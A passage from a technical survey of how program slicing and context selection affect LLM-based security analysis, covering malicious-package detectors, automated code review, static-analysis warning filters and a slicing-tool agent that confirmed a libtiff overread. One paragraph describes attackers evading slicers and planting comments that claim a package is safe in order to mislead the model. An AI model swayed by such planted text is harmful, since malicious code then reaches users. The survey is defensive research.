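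Their tool, CASHEWS, decodes hidden code where it can, separates bundled modules, extracts slices and shortens long names and strings. If the result is still too long, the model reads only the three most suspicious pieces. The researchers tested CASHEWS with newer models on 4,884 JavaScript files, half of them malicious. On the 512 files with more than 25,000 tokens, it lowered the share of malicious files missed by up to 18.6 percentage points. Much of that gain came from files that were too long for the models to read without CASHEWS, which the researchers had counted as missed.

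Across all the files, however, GPT-5.6 Luna missed more malicious code after this processing. Its miss rate rose from 7.3% to 8.0% with a single prompt, and from 9.5% to 13.1% with a three-stage prompt based on SocketAI, the detector in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (2024). For files below 25,000 tokens, which the model could already read in full, the published rates imply that the single-prompt miss rate rose from about 5% to 7%.

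That result is weak evidence about slicing itself, because CASHEWS sliced only 27% of the large files and removed a median of 0.6% of their tokens. It keeps the unsliced code when a file is too complex, when it finds no known sink, or when the code might run text that it builds during execution. Of the 2,442 malicious files, 125 (5%) contained no sink on its list, so a tool that discarded files without a sink to slice from would have missed all of them.

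Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) describe IntelGuard in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*. The system slices code around sensitive calls and gives the model similar examples from security experts' reports. On obfuscated packages, it was right 96.5% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a model that read the code directly. Because IntelGuard also adds expert knowledge, this comparison can't show how much slicing contributed.

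Attackers can also design code to evade the slicer. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues warn that someone who knows the list of sinks could write an attack that uses none of them and put it in a file with harmless code that uses one. The slicer would find a starting point, keep the harmless code and remove the attack. Giving the model whole files offers some protection because the attack stays in the input, but so does any text the attacker has written to mislead the model, such as a comment claiming that the package is safe. MalTotal's slices can also contain such comments because they include whole functions. CASHEWS removes comments before the model reads the code.

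## Reviewing code changes and scanner warnings

A slicer that starts from a list of sensitive calls misses code that makes none of those calls. Two common kinds of review don't need the list. The slice can start at the changed lines when a developer or an AI agent proposes a change, or at the flagged line when a static analyser raises a warning.

### Four ways to slice a change

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, built a reviewer for C++ code at Kuaishou, a video company with nearly 400 million daily users. When a developer submits a merge request (another name for a pull request), the system parses the new version of the code and selects what the model will read in one of four ways:

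- Original Diff gives the model little more than the changed lines.
- Parent Function gives it the smallest function that contains the changes.
- Left Flow starts from the variables that the changed lines set and traces backward to where those variables got their earlier values.
- Full Flow also traces the values that the changed lines read, and adds the signatures of the functions they call. A signature gives a function's name, inputs and output type, but not its body.

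If a change adds the line `len = size + offset`, Left Flow traces `len`, and Full Flow traces `size` and `offset` as well.

Language models then work through the code in four roles:

1. Three reviewers comment on the code separately. They score each comment from 1 to 7 on whether it is more than a nitpick, whether the problem is real and how serious it is. The system discards comments that score 4 or less on either of the first two questions, and keeps each reviewer's five most serious.
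2. A meta-reviewer merges the three lists and drops any comment that only one reviewer made.
3. A validator goes back to the code, scores the remaining comments again and removes the weak ones.
4. A translator puts the comments into the developers' language.

The median merge request takes 6.2 minutes, and the review runs alongside a build process that takes 15 to 30 minutes anyway.

### Forty-five past faults

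For the test, Lu and colleagues collected 45 merge requests, each of which had introduced a fault that cost the company money. On average, a request changed eight C++ files and added 417 lines. With Llama 3.1 405B in every role, the system found this many of the 45 faults:

| Code given to the model | One reviewer, no filter (average of three runs) | Three reviewers, merged | After the validator | Comments not about the fault, after the validator |
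|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diff | 10.7 | 6 | 5 | 90% |
| Parent Function | 14.3 | 9 | 5 | 89% |
| Left Flow | 16.7 | 14 | 9 | 75% |
| Full Flow | 17.7 | 14 | 9 | 78% |

The final difference, nine faults against five, could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.38). The unfiltered results are better evidence that the slices helped. Over three runs, a single reviewer found 8 to 13 faults from the diff and 15 to 18 from Left Flow. Left Flow and Full Flow found the same number of faults after filtering, and Full Flow found slightly more before it, so these counts do not support Lu and colleagues' suggestion that Left Flow did better because longer input distracts the model.

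The results also depended on the type of fault:

| Code given to the model | Security faults found, of 31 | Logic faults found, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Diff | 5 | 0 |
| Parent Function | 1 | 4 |
| Left Flow | 8 | 1 |
| Full Flow | 8 | 1 |

None of the four found either of the two performance faults. Parent Function added the most code but helped find only one security fault, while each kind of flow slice helped find eight (p = 0.03). In MalTotal's tests on malicious packages, by contrast, whole functions did better than bare lines. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a model needs the surrounding code to judge what a package is for but may need only the history of one variable to spot an out-of-bounds array index. Whole functions did better on logic faults, but twelve cases are too few to be sure.

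Lu and colleagues describe their system as twice as good as "standard LLMs" and ten times as good as earlier methods. The tenfold figure compares it with four older models trained to write review comments on isolated snippets. Their system found nine of the 45 faults, while two of the older models found one each and the other two found none. That is a ninefold improvement over the best older models. The improvement is 9.5-fold on the paper's combined score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of faults found and the share of comments that are on target.

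The paper never defines the "standard LLMs" behind the twofold figure. The closest match in its results is the same system reading only the diff, which had a combined score of 10.46, compared with 22.07 for Left Flow. If that is the baseline, the ratio measures only the benefit of slicing, because the diff-only version also has the reviewers and filters. Left Flow still missed 36 of the 45 faults.

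Many of those misses come from the filters. With Left Flow, the validator cut the share of off-target comments from 88% to 75%, but it discarded five of the 14 faults the reviewers had found. The off-target share is a harsh measure because it counts comments about other real problems as false alarms. But every merge request in the test contained a serious fault, so the results don't show how many comments developers would get on harmless changes. The test used open models released in 2024, so the comparison between inputs is more useful today than the totals.

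### Old code that a change can break

Reviewing changes suits AI-written code because agents deliver much of their work as pull requests. The effort of a review then grows with the size of the change rather than the size of the codebase, and the review can finish before the code merges. This advantage disappears when an agent submits a whole application at once, because all of its code is new.

A slice from a change can also miss old code that the change makes dangerous. In the order lookup, suppose the helper `read_param` rejects anything that is not a number, and forty request handlers rely on it. If an agent removes this check while tidying the helper, it creates SQL injection flaws in handlers that nobody has edited. To find them, a slicer would have to trace from the helper to its callers, and none of Kuaishou's four methods collects callers. The slicer also can't start from the deleted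 check, because it is not in the new version. Kuaishou's format can mark deleted lines, so the model might still notice the check is gone, but it would have to guess what depended on it.

The opposite problem arises when new code calls an old function. If a change adds a call to `read_param`, Full Flow supplies the helper's signature, which doesn't show whether the helper checks its input. Two changes that are harmless separately can therefore create a flaw together. One might add a function that runs any text as a database command, for use in maintenance scripts, and another might later pass it text from a web request. A reviewer of the second change needs the old function's body to see the flaw. If a flaw predates these reviews, no slice will start near it until someone changes the code around it.

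### Students reading slices of Tomcat

An experiment with people suggests that slices make part of a review easier. In *On the Effects of Program Slicing for Vulnerability Detection during Code Inspection*, Papotti and colleagues (2024) gave 236 master's students from security courses either original or sliced Java files from Apache Tomcat, a web server, and asked them to identify the vulnerable lines. The files contained four vulnerabilities from the OWASP Top 10, a list of common security risks in web applications. An answer could count as correct if it was close to a vulnerable line.

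Students with slices were more likely to find at least some of the correct lines than students with the original files. Among students who found some, both groups did equally well. The slices seem to have helped students find the right place, but not work out the rest of the flaw.

Part of this benefit may come from luck, because a guess is more likely to succeed in a short file. If any answer within a ten-line region counts as correct, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time in a 1,000-line file and 10% of the time in a 100-line slice. The benefit may also be smaller in reviews of code changes or scanner warnings, where the reader already knows roughly where to look.

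### LLM4FPM and the files behind a warning

Static analysers often raise more warnings than people can check, and most can be false. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Utilizing Precise and Complete Code Context to Guide LLM*, built LLM4FPM to dismiss false warnings about C and C++ code. It has four steps:

1. Joern analyses the project once, and LLM4FPM records which files call functions or use variables defined in other files. For each warning, it follows these references to collect the files that the warning depends on.
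2. LLM4FPM builds a code property graph of those files and adds three kinds of edge. Call edges link each call to the function it starts and each argument to the matching parameter. Structural edges link an `if` to its `else` and a block to the blocks inside it. Variable edges link a declaration to each use.
3. A slicer searches the extended graph from the position of the warning and returns the lines it reaches, with their original line numbers.
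4. Qwen2.5-32B, a small open model, reads the slice and the warning and answers five times. The majority decides whether the warning is a real bug, a false alarm or unknown.

The extra edges fill gaps in Joern's graph. In a 17-line example, a slice from the standard graph has only three lines and leaves out the call that supplies the function's argument.

The file search matters when the answer lies far from the warning. In one test program, the code does roughly this:

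```
a.c:    data = 7
        (pass data on through functions in other files)

e.c:    sink(data):
            buffer = array of 10 numbers
            if data >= 0:
                buffer[data] = 1     # warning: possible overflow
```

A model given only `sink` classified the warning as a real bug, because nothing in `sink` keeps `data` below 10. When given LLM4FPM's slice, which includes code from `a.c` showing that `data` is always 7, the model classified the warning as a false positive.

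Chen and colleagues tested the system on 7,194 warnings about Juliet, a collection of small artificial programs. In one ablation, the model read the relevant files in full. In the other, the slicer worked only on the file that contained the warning. They counted "unknown" as an error.

| What the model read | Accuracy | False warnings dismissed, of 1,100 | Real flaws not confirmed, of 6,094 |
|---|---|---|---|
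| Slices of all relevant files | 98.2% | 990 (90%) | 22 |
| All relevant files, whole | 95.2% | 804 (73%) | 53 |
| Slices of one file | 90.2% | 531 (48%) | 139 |

Accuracy understates these differences because 85% of the warnings were real, so a model that confirmed every warning would be right 85% of the time. Slicing raised the share of false warnings that the model dismissed from 73% to 90%. Forty of the whole-file inputs were too long for the model, which explains at most 40 of the 217 extra errors. Finding the right files mattered even more than slicing them, since the model dismissed fewer than half of the false warnings without the file search.

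The comparison is fairer than LLMxCPG's ablation in one respect, because the model had not been trained on slices. But Juliet is an easy test, since the model may have seen the programs in training and function names such as `CWE121_good` can reveal the answer.

Chen and colleagues checked by hand a random sample of 50 warnings from eight large open-source projects. They confirmed that 43 were false and couldn't decide on the other seven. LLM4FPM had dismissed 37 of the 43 (86%). Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Benchmarks* that this sample contained no confirmed real flaw, so it can't show whether LLM4FPM would dismiss one.

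All six failures came from code selection. In four, Joern couldn't parse code with many compile options, so the slicer used the whole function instead. In the other two, the slice lacked a function that the model needed. In a separate check on warnings about libtiff, an image library, the model made seven errors. Three had a similar cause, and in the other four the model had the relevant code but misread it. Some slices from real projects were still hundreds or thousands of lines long.

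Processing each warning took 4.7 seconds on a server with four graphics cards and used about 6,800 tokens, only 900 of them input. Chen and colleagues calculate a saving of $0.38 per warning compared with GPT-4, using 2024 prices and excluding the cost of their own server.

### BugLens and Vulnhalla fetch code on request

LLM4FPM sets the slice before the model reads anything. BugLens starts with the code around a warning and lets the model request the definitions of functions, variables and data structures until it decides it has enough context (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*).

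BugLens first asks what would happen if an attacker could give the tainted value any value at all, ignoring every check in the code. If the result could be neither memory corruption nor a crash, it dismisses the warning. Otherwise, it works out the conditions for reaching the dangerous operation, collects the checks along the way, and determines when each check applies and which values it lets through. Li and colleagues illustrate the last step with a function like this:

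```
clamp_num(config, num):
    if config and num > ARR_SIZE:
        num = ARR_SIZE
    return num
```

The function limits `num` only when `config` is on. Researchers found that models tend to call code safe when it contains a check, without determining whether the check always runs.

Li and colleagues tested BugLens with OpenAI's o3-mini on 251 warnings from Suture, an academic taint analyser, about device drivers in an Android phone's Linux kernel. Only 24 of the warnings were real, a precision of 0.10. BugLens kept all 24 and nine false ones, which raised precision to 0.72. In an earlier semi-automated review, people had kept 20 of the real warnings and 25 false ones. Li and colleagues found the other four real bugs when they examined the warnings BugLens kept.

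This gives BugLens a recall of 1.00, but only among the bugs that Suture had flagged. Even among those, the true recall could be lower, because this process would have missed any real bug that both the earlier reviewers and BugLens dismissed.

In a comparison on 120 cases with 22 real bugs, the instructions made a large difference:

| Model | Bugs missed / false alarms, simple prompt | Bugs missed / false alarms, full BugLens |
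|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 / 7 | 0 / 3 |
| o1 | 18 / 6 | 3 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 / 23 | 1 / 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 / 42 | 4 / 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 / 24 | 12 / 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 / 51 | 13 / 2 |

BugLens reduced false alarms for nearly every model, but it made Gemini and Claude miss more than half of the real bugs. Li and colleagues wrote part of the guidance after studying bugs that BugLens had missed, so the guidance may suit o3-mini and this kernel better than other models and code. BugLens also accepts the static analysis results without checking them, and half of the ten false alarms they analysed came from errors in those results, such as a wrongly traced data flow. Analysing the 120 cases cost $8.62, or about seven cents each.

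*Vulnhalla* (Kosman, 2025) describes a similar tool from the security company CyberArk that works on CodeQL warnings. The model starts with the full function containing the warning and can ask for its callers, data structures, global variables and macros. Speed was the main obstacle. CodeQL raised 46,589 warnings on FFmpeg, a video library, and each new query to fetch code took about 2.5 minutes, so one query per warning would have taken 81 days. Kosman instead ran a single query that listed every function in a table, after which each lookup took about three seconds.

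Kosman also tried ChatGPT-5.1 on a false warning about a short program that copies text between two buffers of equal size. Given only the line with the copy, or that line and its neighbours, the model answered that it needed more code. Given the whole program, it wrongly confirmed the bug. Its response correctly identified that the copy used the source's size, as the warning stated, but did not check whether the source could be too big for the destination. To prevent this, Kosman made the model first answer questions about where each buffer is declared, how big it is and whether its size changes.

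In two days and for less than $80, Vulnhalla helped find seven confirmed vulnerabilities, including ones in the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and the Redis database. This is strong evidence that the method finds real flaws, but it doesn't show how many others the model dismissed.

### Different rules, different results

Deshapriya and colleagues tested three models on Java warnings they had labelled themselves. The warnings came from running two analysers, PMD and SonarQube, on Tomcat and on snippets from Stack Overflow. The researchers chose a slicing method for each of the analysers' rules. For a missing comment, the model read one line, and for other rules it read lines connected through the syntax tree or data dependences. They checked the slices by hand and found none that lacked necessary code.

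| Warnings | Number | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMD, Stack Overflow | 139 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| PMD, Tomcat | 117 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| SonarQube, Stack Overflow | 150 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| SonarQube, Tomcat | 298 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The figures are accuracies, and the last column is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. On PMD's warnings about Tomcat, the models were only barely more accurate than that baseline. The best model's F1 ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the four sets. Over all 704 warnings, o4-mini was right 87% of the time, Gemini 86% and OpenReasoning 83%.

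Most of these rules concern code quality, not security, and all three models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how well current models judge security warnings. But they show that accuracy depends heavily on the rule. The models judged at least 103 of 105 indentation warnings correctly, but at most 26 of 45 warnings in Tomcat about one object reaching too far into another. Since the slices held the necessary code, more code would probably not have fixed those errors. Voting among five answers or having models debate mostly didn't help either, and cost four to five times as much.

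### Flaws without a warning

A filter can remove warnings but not add them, so the whole system's recall cannot exceed the analyser's. Deshapriya and colleagues cite an experiment in which Apostolidis and colleagues ran Cppcheck, a free analyser for C and C++, on Big-Vul, a collection of past vulnerabilities. Its precision was 5.9% and its recall 46.9%. Filtering its warnings with a small trained model raised precision to 96.2% but lowered recall to 40.7%. Even a perfect filter would have left 53% of the flaws unreported. On a second collection, Cppcheck's recall was 6.9%, so a perfect filter would have left 93% of the flaws there unreported.

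A cheap filter can still raise recall indirectly by making a more permissive analyser affordable, as it did for noperator's broad query on ksmbd. At BugLens's seven cents a warning, checking all 46,589 warnings about FFmpeg would cost about $3,300.

Broader rules work only for flaws that someone can describe as a pattern. Rules can miss a flaw, as noperator's rules missed the logoff flaw in ksmbd. Finding such a flaw takes a reviewer that can start somewhere other than a warning, such as an agent that explores the code for itself.

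## Tests in which more cross-function code did not help

LLM4FPM judged warnings better when it was given code from other files, and its slicer used the position of each warning to find that code. In some tests where models had to judge a function without a warning, they did no better with the function's callers and callees than with the function alone, and some did worse.

### A flaw split between two files

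Some flaws can't be judged from one function. libgit2 is a C library that lets other programs work with Git repositories. In older versions, a remote attacker could crash a program that used it by sending an empty packet, according to NVD's *CVE-2016-10129 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. Each packet starts with its own length in four characters, so an empty packet is just `0004`. The code did roughly this:

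```
smart_pkt.c:
    parse_line(pkt, data):
        len = length at the start of data
        if len == 4:
            return SUCCESS          # leaves pkt as it was
        pkt = a new packet built from data
        return SUCCESS

smart_protocol.c:
    recv_pkt():
        pkt = NULL
        err = parse_line(pkt, data)
        if err:
            return err
        read pkt->type              # crashes if pkt is NULL
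```

Neither function is clearly wrong by itself. The parser can report success without supplying a packet, which is harmless if every caller checks for a missing one. `recv_pkt` doesn't check, but it wouldn't need to if the parser always supplied a packet on success. The fix, libgit2's *smart_pkt* (2017), made the parser return an error for an empty packet. A later version of libgit2 still reads `pkt->type` without a check, which is safe with the new parser.

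A slicer could start from `pkt` on the last line of `recv_pkt`. The slice needs the line that sets `pkt` to NULL, the call to the parser, the error check and the parser's test for an empty packet. A slicer that followed only data dependences from `pkt` would miss that test, because its branch never sets `pkt`. But the program reaches the last line only if `err` indicates success, and `err` gets its value from the parser's `return` lines, so a slicer that also follows control dependences finds the branch. A complete slice would also include the code that builds ordinary packets, because that code sets `pkt` too.

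A reviewer who starts at the parser has to search its callers instead, and the choice of caller matters. The repair, copied in openSUSE's *File libgit2-empty-lines-as-errors.patch of Package libgit2*, removes eight lines from a different caller. Those lines begin with a comment about packets with no content, so this caller had apparently already started handling such packets. A model that read the parser with only this caller might reasonably have judged the code safe.

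### Four models with callers and callees

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, used the libgit2 flaw to explain why models might need more than one function. They then tested four inexpensive models on 509 C, C++ and Python vulnerabilities from ReposVul. They gave the models each flawed function in up to three forms: alone, with the functions it calls directly, or with the functions that call it directly. The models had to explain their assessment and then label the code vulnerable or safe.

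The researchers couldn't extract callers and callees for every function. For a fair comparison, they looked at functions that a model had judged both alone and with the added code, which gave 140 to 237 functions per comparison. The figures are the share that the model labelled vulnerable:

| Model | Alone → with callees | Alone → with callers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.992 → 0.979 | 0.968 → 0.977 |
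| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.000 → 0.955 | 0.993 → 0.964 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.896 → 0.842 | 0.878 → 0.770 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.738 → 0.540 | 0.706 → 0.692 |

GPT-4.1 Mini lost 20 percentage points when also given callees, and GPT-5 Mini lost 11 when also given callers. Of the eight changes, only these two were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Claude Haiku caught three fewer flaws with callees and two more with callers. The extra code roughly doubled the input, from an average of 2,367 tokens for a C function alone to 4,785 with callees and 4,586 with callers.

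These figures measure only recall, because every function in the test was vulnerable. Gemini scored 1.000 on 157 functions, but a model that answered "vulnerable" every time without reading the code would get the same score. Lira and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false alarms.

The lack of safe functions also makes the drops hard to interpret, because the published results are consistent with overall accuracy either rising or falling. Suppose GPT-4.1 Mini had also judged the repaired versions, and had wrongly flagged 70% of them when it read functions alone but 30% when it also read callees. Its accuracy over both versions would have risen from 0.52 to 0.62, even though it caught fewer flaws. If it had wrongly flagged 70% both times, its accuracy would have fallen from 0.52 to 0.42.

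A tendency to flag everything is a realistic concern. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, the full-size version of GPT-4.1 Mini, on flawed functions from PrimeVul and their repaired versions. GPT-4.1's precision and recall imply that it flagged 83% of the flawed functions and 79% of the repaired ones.

The models' explanations offer some evidence that they did more than guess. One of the researchers graded the explanations for 251 functions that the models had read without callers or callees, and found that Claude Haiku had identified the right type of flaw, location and cause in 243. However, the flaws were public and may have been in the models' training data. Nobody graded the explanations that models gave after reading callers or callees, so we don't know whether the extra code improved them.

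The choice of functions probably also limited the benefit of the extra code. Lira and colleagues selected functions that had callers or callees, but the flaws didn't necessarily depend on them. They cite an earlier study in which 24.3% of vulnerabilities in real projects involved more than one function. If their own sample was similar, the added code was irrelevant to about three-quarters of the flaws. Even when a flaw did involve several functions, the relevant code might have been in the callers when only the callees were added, or the reverse. For the libgit2 parser, the callees could not have shown that a caller fails to check for a missing packet.

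The models also read neighbouring functions in full, so the study tested a larger input rather than slicing.

### CPRVul selects context and trains a model to reason

Li, Zhang and colleagues used paired functions throughout their study, so their results show whether added code helps a model tell flawed code from repaired code. They first trained two small, older code models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, to label functions from PrimeVul and two similar collections, TitanVul and CleanVul. They trained each model once on functions alone and once on functions followed by the raw text of callers, callees and global variables.

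| Collection | CodeBERT, alone → with raw context | UniXcoder, alone → with raw context |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 53.2% → 52.5% | 56.7% → 54.2% |
| TitanVul | 54.4% → 53.9% | 63.7% → 62.9% |
| CleanVul | 55.7% → 52.5% | 58.2% → 55.2% |

Accuracy fell in all six comparisons, by at most 3.2 points. But CodeBERT's F1 on PrimeVul rose from 55.6% to 59.8%, because the extra text made the model label more functions as vulnerable. This would have looked like an improvement if only F1 had been reported.

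Both models had a limit of 1,024 tokens for the function and its context together. The functions in the researchers' data averaged about eight callees, so much of the context can't have fit. The drops are therefore weak evidence about models that can read all of the context.

The researchers then built CPRVul, which prepares the context before a model judges the function:

1. A static analysis of the repository builds a code property graph and collects the function's callers, callees and global variables.
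2. GPT-4.1 writes a short security profile of each. For a caller, the profile records where its data comes from and whether it checks that data. For a callee, it might record that the function copies memory without checking bounds.
3. GPT-4.1 scores how relevant each item is to the function under review, and CPRVul keeps the highest-scoring ones that fit.
4. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder reads the function and the selected context, reasons about them in a fixed format and gives its judgement.

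GPT-4.1 wrote examples of reasoning for training the last model. It was given the answer, in the form of the repair, the description of the vulnerability and the programmer's notes on the change. Qwen was given none of this during the test.

With 32 billion parameters, CPRVul reached 67.8% accuracy on PrimeVul, compared with UniXcoder's 56.7% on functions alone. That comparison mixes better context with a far larger model and different training, so the ablation is more informative:

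| Version of CPRVul | PrimeVul | TitanVul | CleanVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67.8% | 73.8% | 64.9% |
| Without context profiling and selection | 65.4% | 72.2% | 62.5% |
| Without reasoning | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.4% |

Preparing the context added only 1.6 to 2.4 points, while reasoning added 12.5 to 21.4. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the version without profiling and selection received raw context or no context. If it received none, cross-function code added at most 2.4 points on any of the three collections.

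The version without reasoning had selected context and 32 billion parameters, yet on every collection it did worse than UniXcoder, a much smaller model that read only the function. Either the context hurt it badly or its training went poorly. The researchers could have found out which by training the same Qwen model to label functions alone without reasoning, but they didn't. They did give the selected context to CodeBERT and UniXcoder, and accuracy again fell in all six comparisons. Selecting better context was therefore not enough for models trained only to output a label.

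The results varied greatly by type of flaw. On PrimeVul's 48 functions involving permissions and access control, CPRVul was right 79% of the time and UniXcoder 52%. The researchers suggest that such checks are often spread over several functions. On 29 functions involving double frees in TitanVul, CPRVul was right 62% of the time and UniXcoder 69%, though both this sample and the PrimeVul one are small. A model has to follow the order in which the program frees memory on different paths to spot a double free, and a list of profiles contains little information about order.

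The same paper reports that LLMxCPG's accuracy on PrimeVul was 50.4%, no better than random guessing. LLMxCPG's own paper had reported 72.5% on a narrower sample of PrimeVul.

### Context built by slicing

A study from 2025 reached a more favourable conclusion about context. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, argued that earlier tests had made models look worse than they were by withholding code. One of their examples is CVE-2017-7875, in which a program stores a message's length in a variable that can't count past 65,535. The program then reserves too little memory for a long message and writes past the end. The repair makes the variable bigger:

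```
get_message(data):
    len = len + size of data            # repaired: len can now hold large values
    message = erealloc(message, len + 1)
    append data to message

erealloc(p, n):
    p = realloc(p, n)
    if p is NULL:
        exit the program
    return p
```

GPT-4o read only the repaired `get_message` and reported that `erealloc` might fail and return NULL. The concern was reasonable without seeing `erealloc`'s code, but the function actually stops the program when it fails. Here, including the callee's code would help a model recognize that the code is safe. A test made up entirely of vulnerable functions can't show this benefit.

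The researchers built a framework called CORRECT, which contains 2,000 pairs of flawed and repaired functions from 364 projects. They tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs. They used Joern to slice backward and forward around each flaw, and included callees to a call depth of two, along with the relevant type definitions and global variables. Both versions of a function came with the same context, so a model could tell them apart only by the repair. In the full collection, the context averaged 13,249 tokens, more than eight times the length of the function.

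When the models read functions alone, most had accuracy and precision between 0.50 and 0.55. With context and a new scoring method, DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.67 accuracy and nearly 0.8 precision. It judged both versions correctly in 37% of pairs, compared with 25% for random answers, and flagged both in about 10%.

The added context can't explain all of this improvement, because the scoring changed too. Under the usual method, any report on a repaired function counts as a false alarm. Under CORRECT's stricter mode, it counts only if the model's explanation describes the flaw that the repair removed. If the explanation describes something else, CORRECT tells the model to ignore that issue and try again, up to four times. This is reasonable, since a repaired function may have other flaws, but it would raise precision even if the context were useless. The researchers also ran the models with context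 under the usual scoring, which isolates the effect of the context, but they based their main argument on results in which both the context and the scoring had changed.

The models also had help that a reviewer of new code would lack, yet their recall stayed below 0.5. The slices started from the known flaw, the prompt named its general type, and comments in the code marked the lines to examine. The test therefore mainly measured whether a model recognised a flaw when someone pointed to it.

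DeepSeek-R1's remaining false alarms mostly came from misjudging repairs it had identified. The researchers examined 21 cases in which R1 wrongly flagged a repaired function that DeepSeek-V3, a model without built-in reasoning, had cleared. In 19 of them, R1 identified the repair but judged it inadequate. In six of those 19, it first reached the right answer and then reversed it.

CORRECT's slices contain callees but no callers. Li and colleagues left out callers' expectations after finding that only two of the 50 repairs they checked by hand depended on them. The empty-packet branch in the libgit2 parser is dangerous because of what its callers expect, so a slice without callers would not show why. The omission may also explain why the models' best F1 was 0.61 on access control but 0.70 on errors such as out-of-bounds access.

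### Testing flawed and repaired versions together

A pair of versions reveals a bias that recall hides. The following table gives both measures for two simple strategies and two models. The GPT-4 figures come from an earlier test on functions alone, which the CORRECT researchers cite, and DeepSeek-R1's recall is the sum of its rounded results for pairs:

| Reviewer | Flawed versions flagged | Pairs with both versions right |
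|---|---|---|
| Always answers "vulnerable" | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, functions alone | 67% | 13% |
| Random answers | 50% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with context | about 47% | 37% |

The two models worked on different functions under different scoring rules, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the four reviewers rank in exactly opposite orders in the two columns. The reviewer that never reads the code ranks first on the only measure available to Lira and colleagues.

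The two versions in a pair are harder to tell apart than most flawed and safe code in a real project. A test also needs ordinary functions in realistic proportions to estimate false alarms in such a project.

### How the results can fit together

GPT-4.1 Mini's drop and DeepSeek-R1's gain could both come from models becoming more selective. A model that learns from a callee that a dangerous-looking value is harmless will report fewer flaws. If some of the reports it drops were correct, its recall falls, and a test without safe code measures only that loss. A test on pairs also counts the false alarms it avoids. This would explain how recall could stay below 0.5 in CORRECT while precision rose. It can't explain why added code lowered the accuracy of CodeBERT and UniXcoder on balanced pairs.

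Those drops are more likely to come from irrelevant code. CPRVul's raw context and the neighbours in the four-model test were whole functions that happened to be one call away, whereas CORRECT chose its context by dependence on the flaw. CORRECT's input was also the longest of the three, so length alone doesn't make extra code harmful. MalTotal's recall also rose and then fell as call depth grew, although by only a few samples.

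Model strength also seems to matter. Without context, an eight-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. With CORRECT's context and scoring, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Claude Haiku and Gemini also held up better than the GPT models when they read callers and callees, but they were already flagging nearly every function, so extra code could hardly improve their scores. None of the three studies tested the most capable models of late 2026, which may handle irrelevant code better.

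Training may also explain why more cross-function code did not help. CPRVul's large gain from reasoning suggests that a model needs training to connect a function to its context. Similarly, LLMxCPG's labelling model did badly on full code after training only on slices.

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. The same model would judge both versions of each function four times: alone, with whole neighbouring functions, with a slice of those neighbours, and with an equal amount of unrelated code. If the slice beat the whole neighbours, the gain would come from removing irrelevant lines. If unrelated code hurt the model's judgments as much as whole neighbours did, length would be the problem. The experiment would also need to separate flaws that depend on another function from those that don't. For a flaw like libgit2's, a model that confidently picks the right version from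 the parser alone may have memorised the repair from its training data.

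## Agents that fetch their own context

CORRECT and CPRVul both selected the model's context before the model read anything. An agent can instead start with one function, identify a possible bug, fetch the code that would confirm or refute it, and then revise its assessment. In the libgit2 case, an agent that began with `recv_pkt` could fetch the body of `parse_line` and find the empty-packet branch there, whereas a slicer has to include that branch in advance.

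An agent can fetch code that a fixed slice leaves out, but only if it notices that the code is missing. If it assumes that `parse_line` always supplies a packet, it will never read the branch that doesn't supply one. BugLens and Vulnhalla already let a model request code, but the model starts from a scanner's warning.

### Slicing and taint tracking as tools

*Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (Lekssays, 2026) describes codebadger, which lets an agent use Joern without writing Joern queries. The agent calls a ready-made tool such as `get_program_slice` and names a line or a call. Codebadger runs the query and returns the code. Other tools list functions, trace where a value came from, follow tainted data to a sink, map which functions call which, and look for bounds checks near a memory access.

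In the fullest example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for memory errors in libtiff, an image library with 127,000 lines of code. Lekssays pointed it to one file and asked for buffer underflows. The function at fault does roughly this:

```
gtStripContig(img):
    for each strip of the image:
        read the strip into buf
        pos = start of the row + img.col_offset * samples per pixel
        copy pixels, starting at buf + pos
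```

The setting `col_offset` tells the function to skip some columns on the left of the image, and nothing checks that it is smaller than the image's width. The agent worked as follows:

1. It listed the file's functions and picked out those that read strips and tiles, the blocks in which the format stores pixels.
2. It read their source and became suspicious of the arithmetic behind `pos`.
3. It looked for the origin of the offsets and found that they come from a structure whose fields go unchecked.
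4. It traced the data dependences of `pos` backward and confirmed that `col_offset` feeds into it.
5. It searched for bounds checks and found one only after the memory access.
6. It wrote a Joern query of its own to confirm that no earlier check existed.
7. It requested a slice from the call that copies the pixels, and used the arithmetic in the slice to choose an offset of 356 for an image 256 pixels wide.
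8. It compiled libtiff with AddressSanitizer, which reports invalid memory accesses while a program runs, and its test program read past the end of the buffer.

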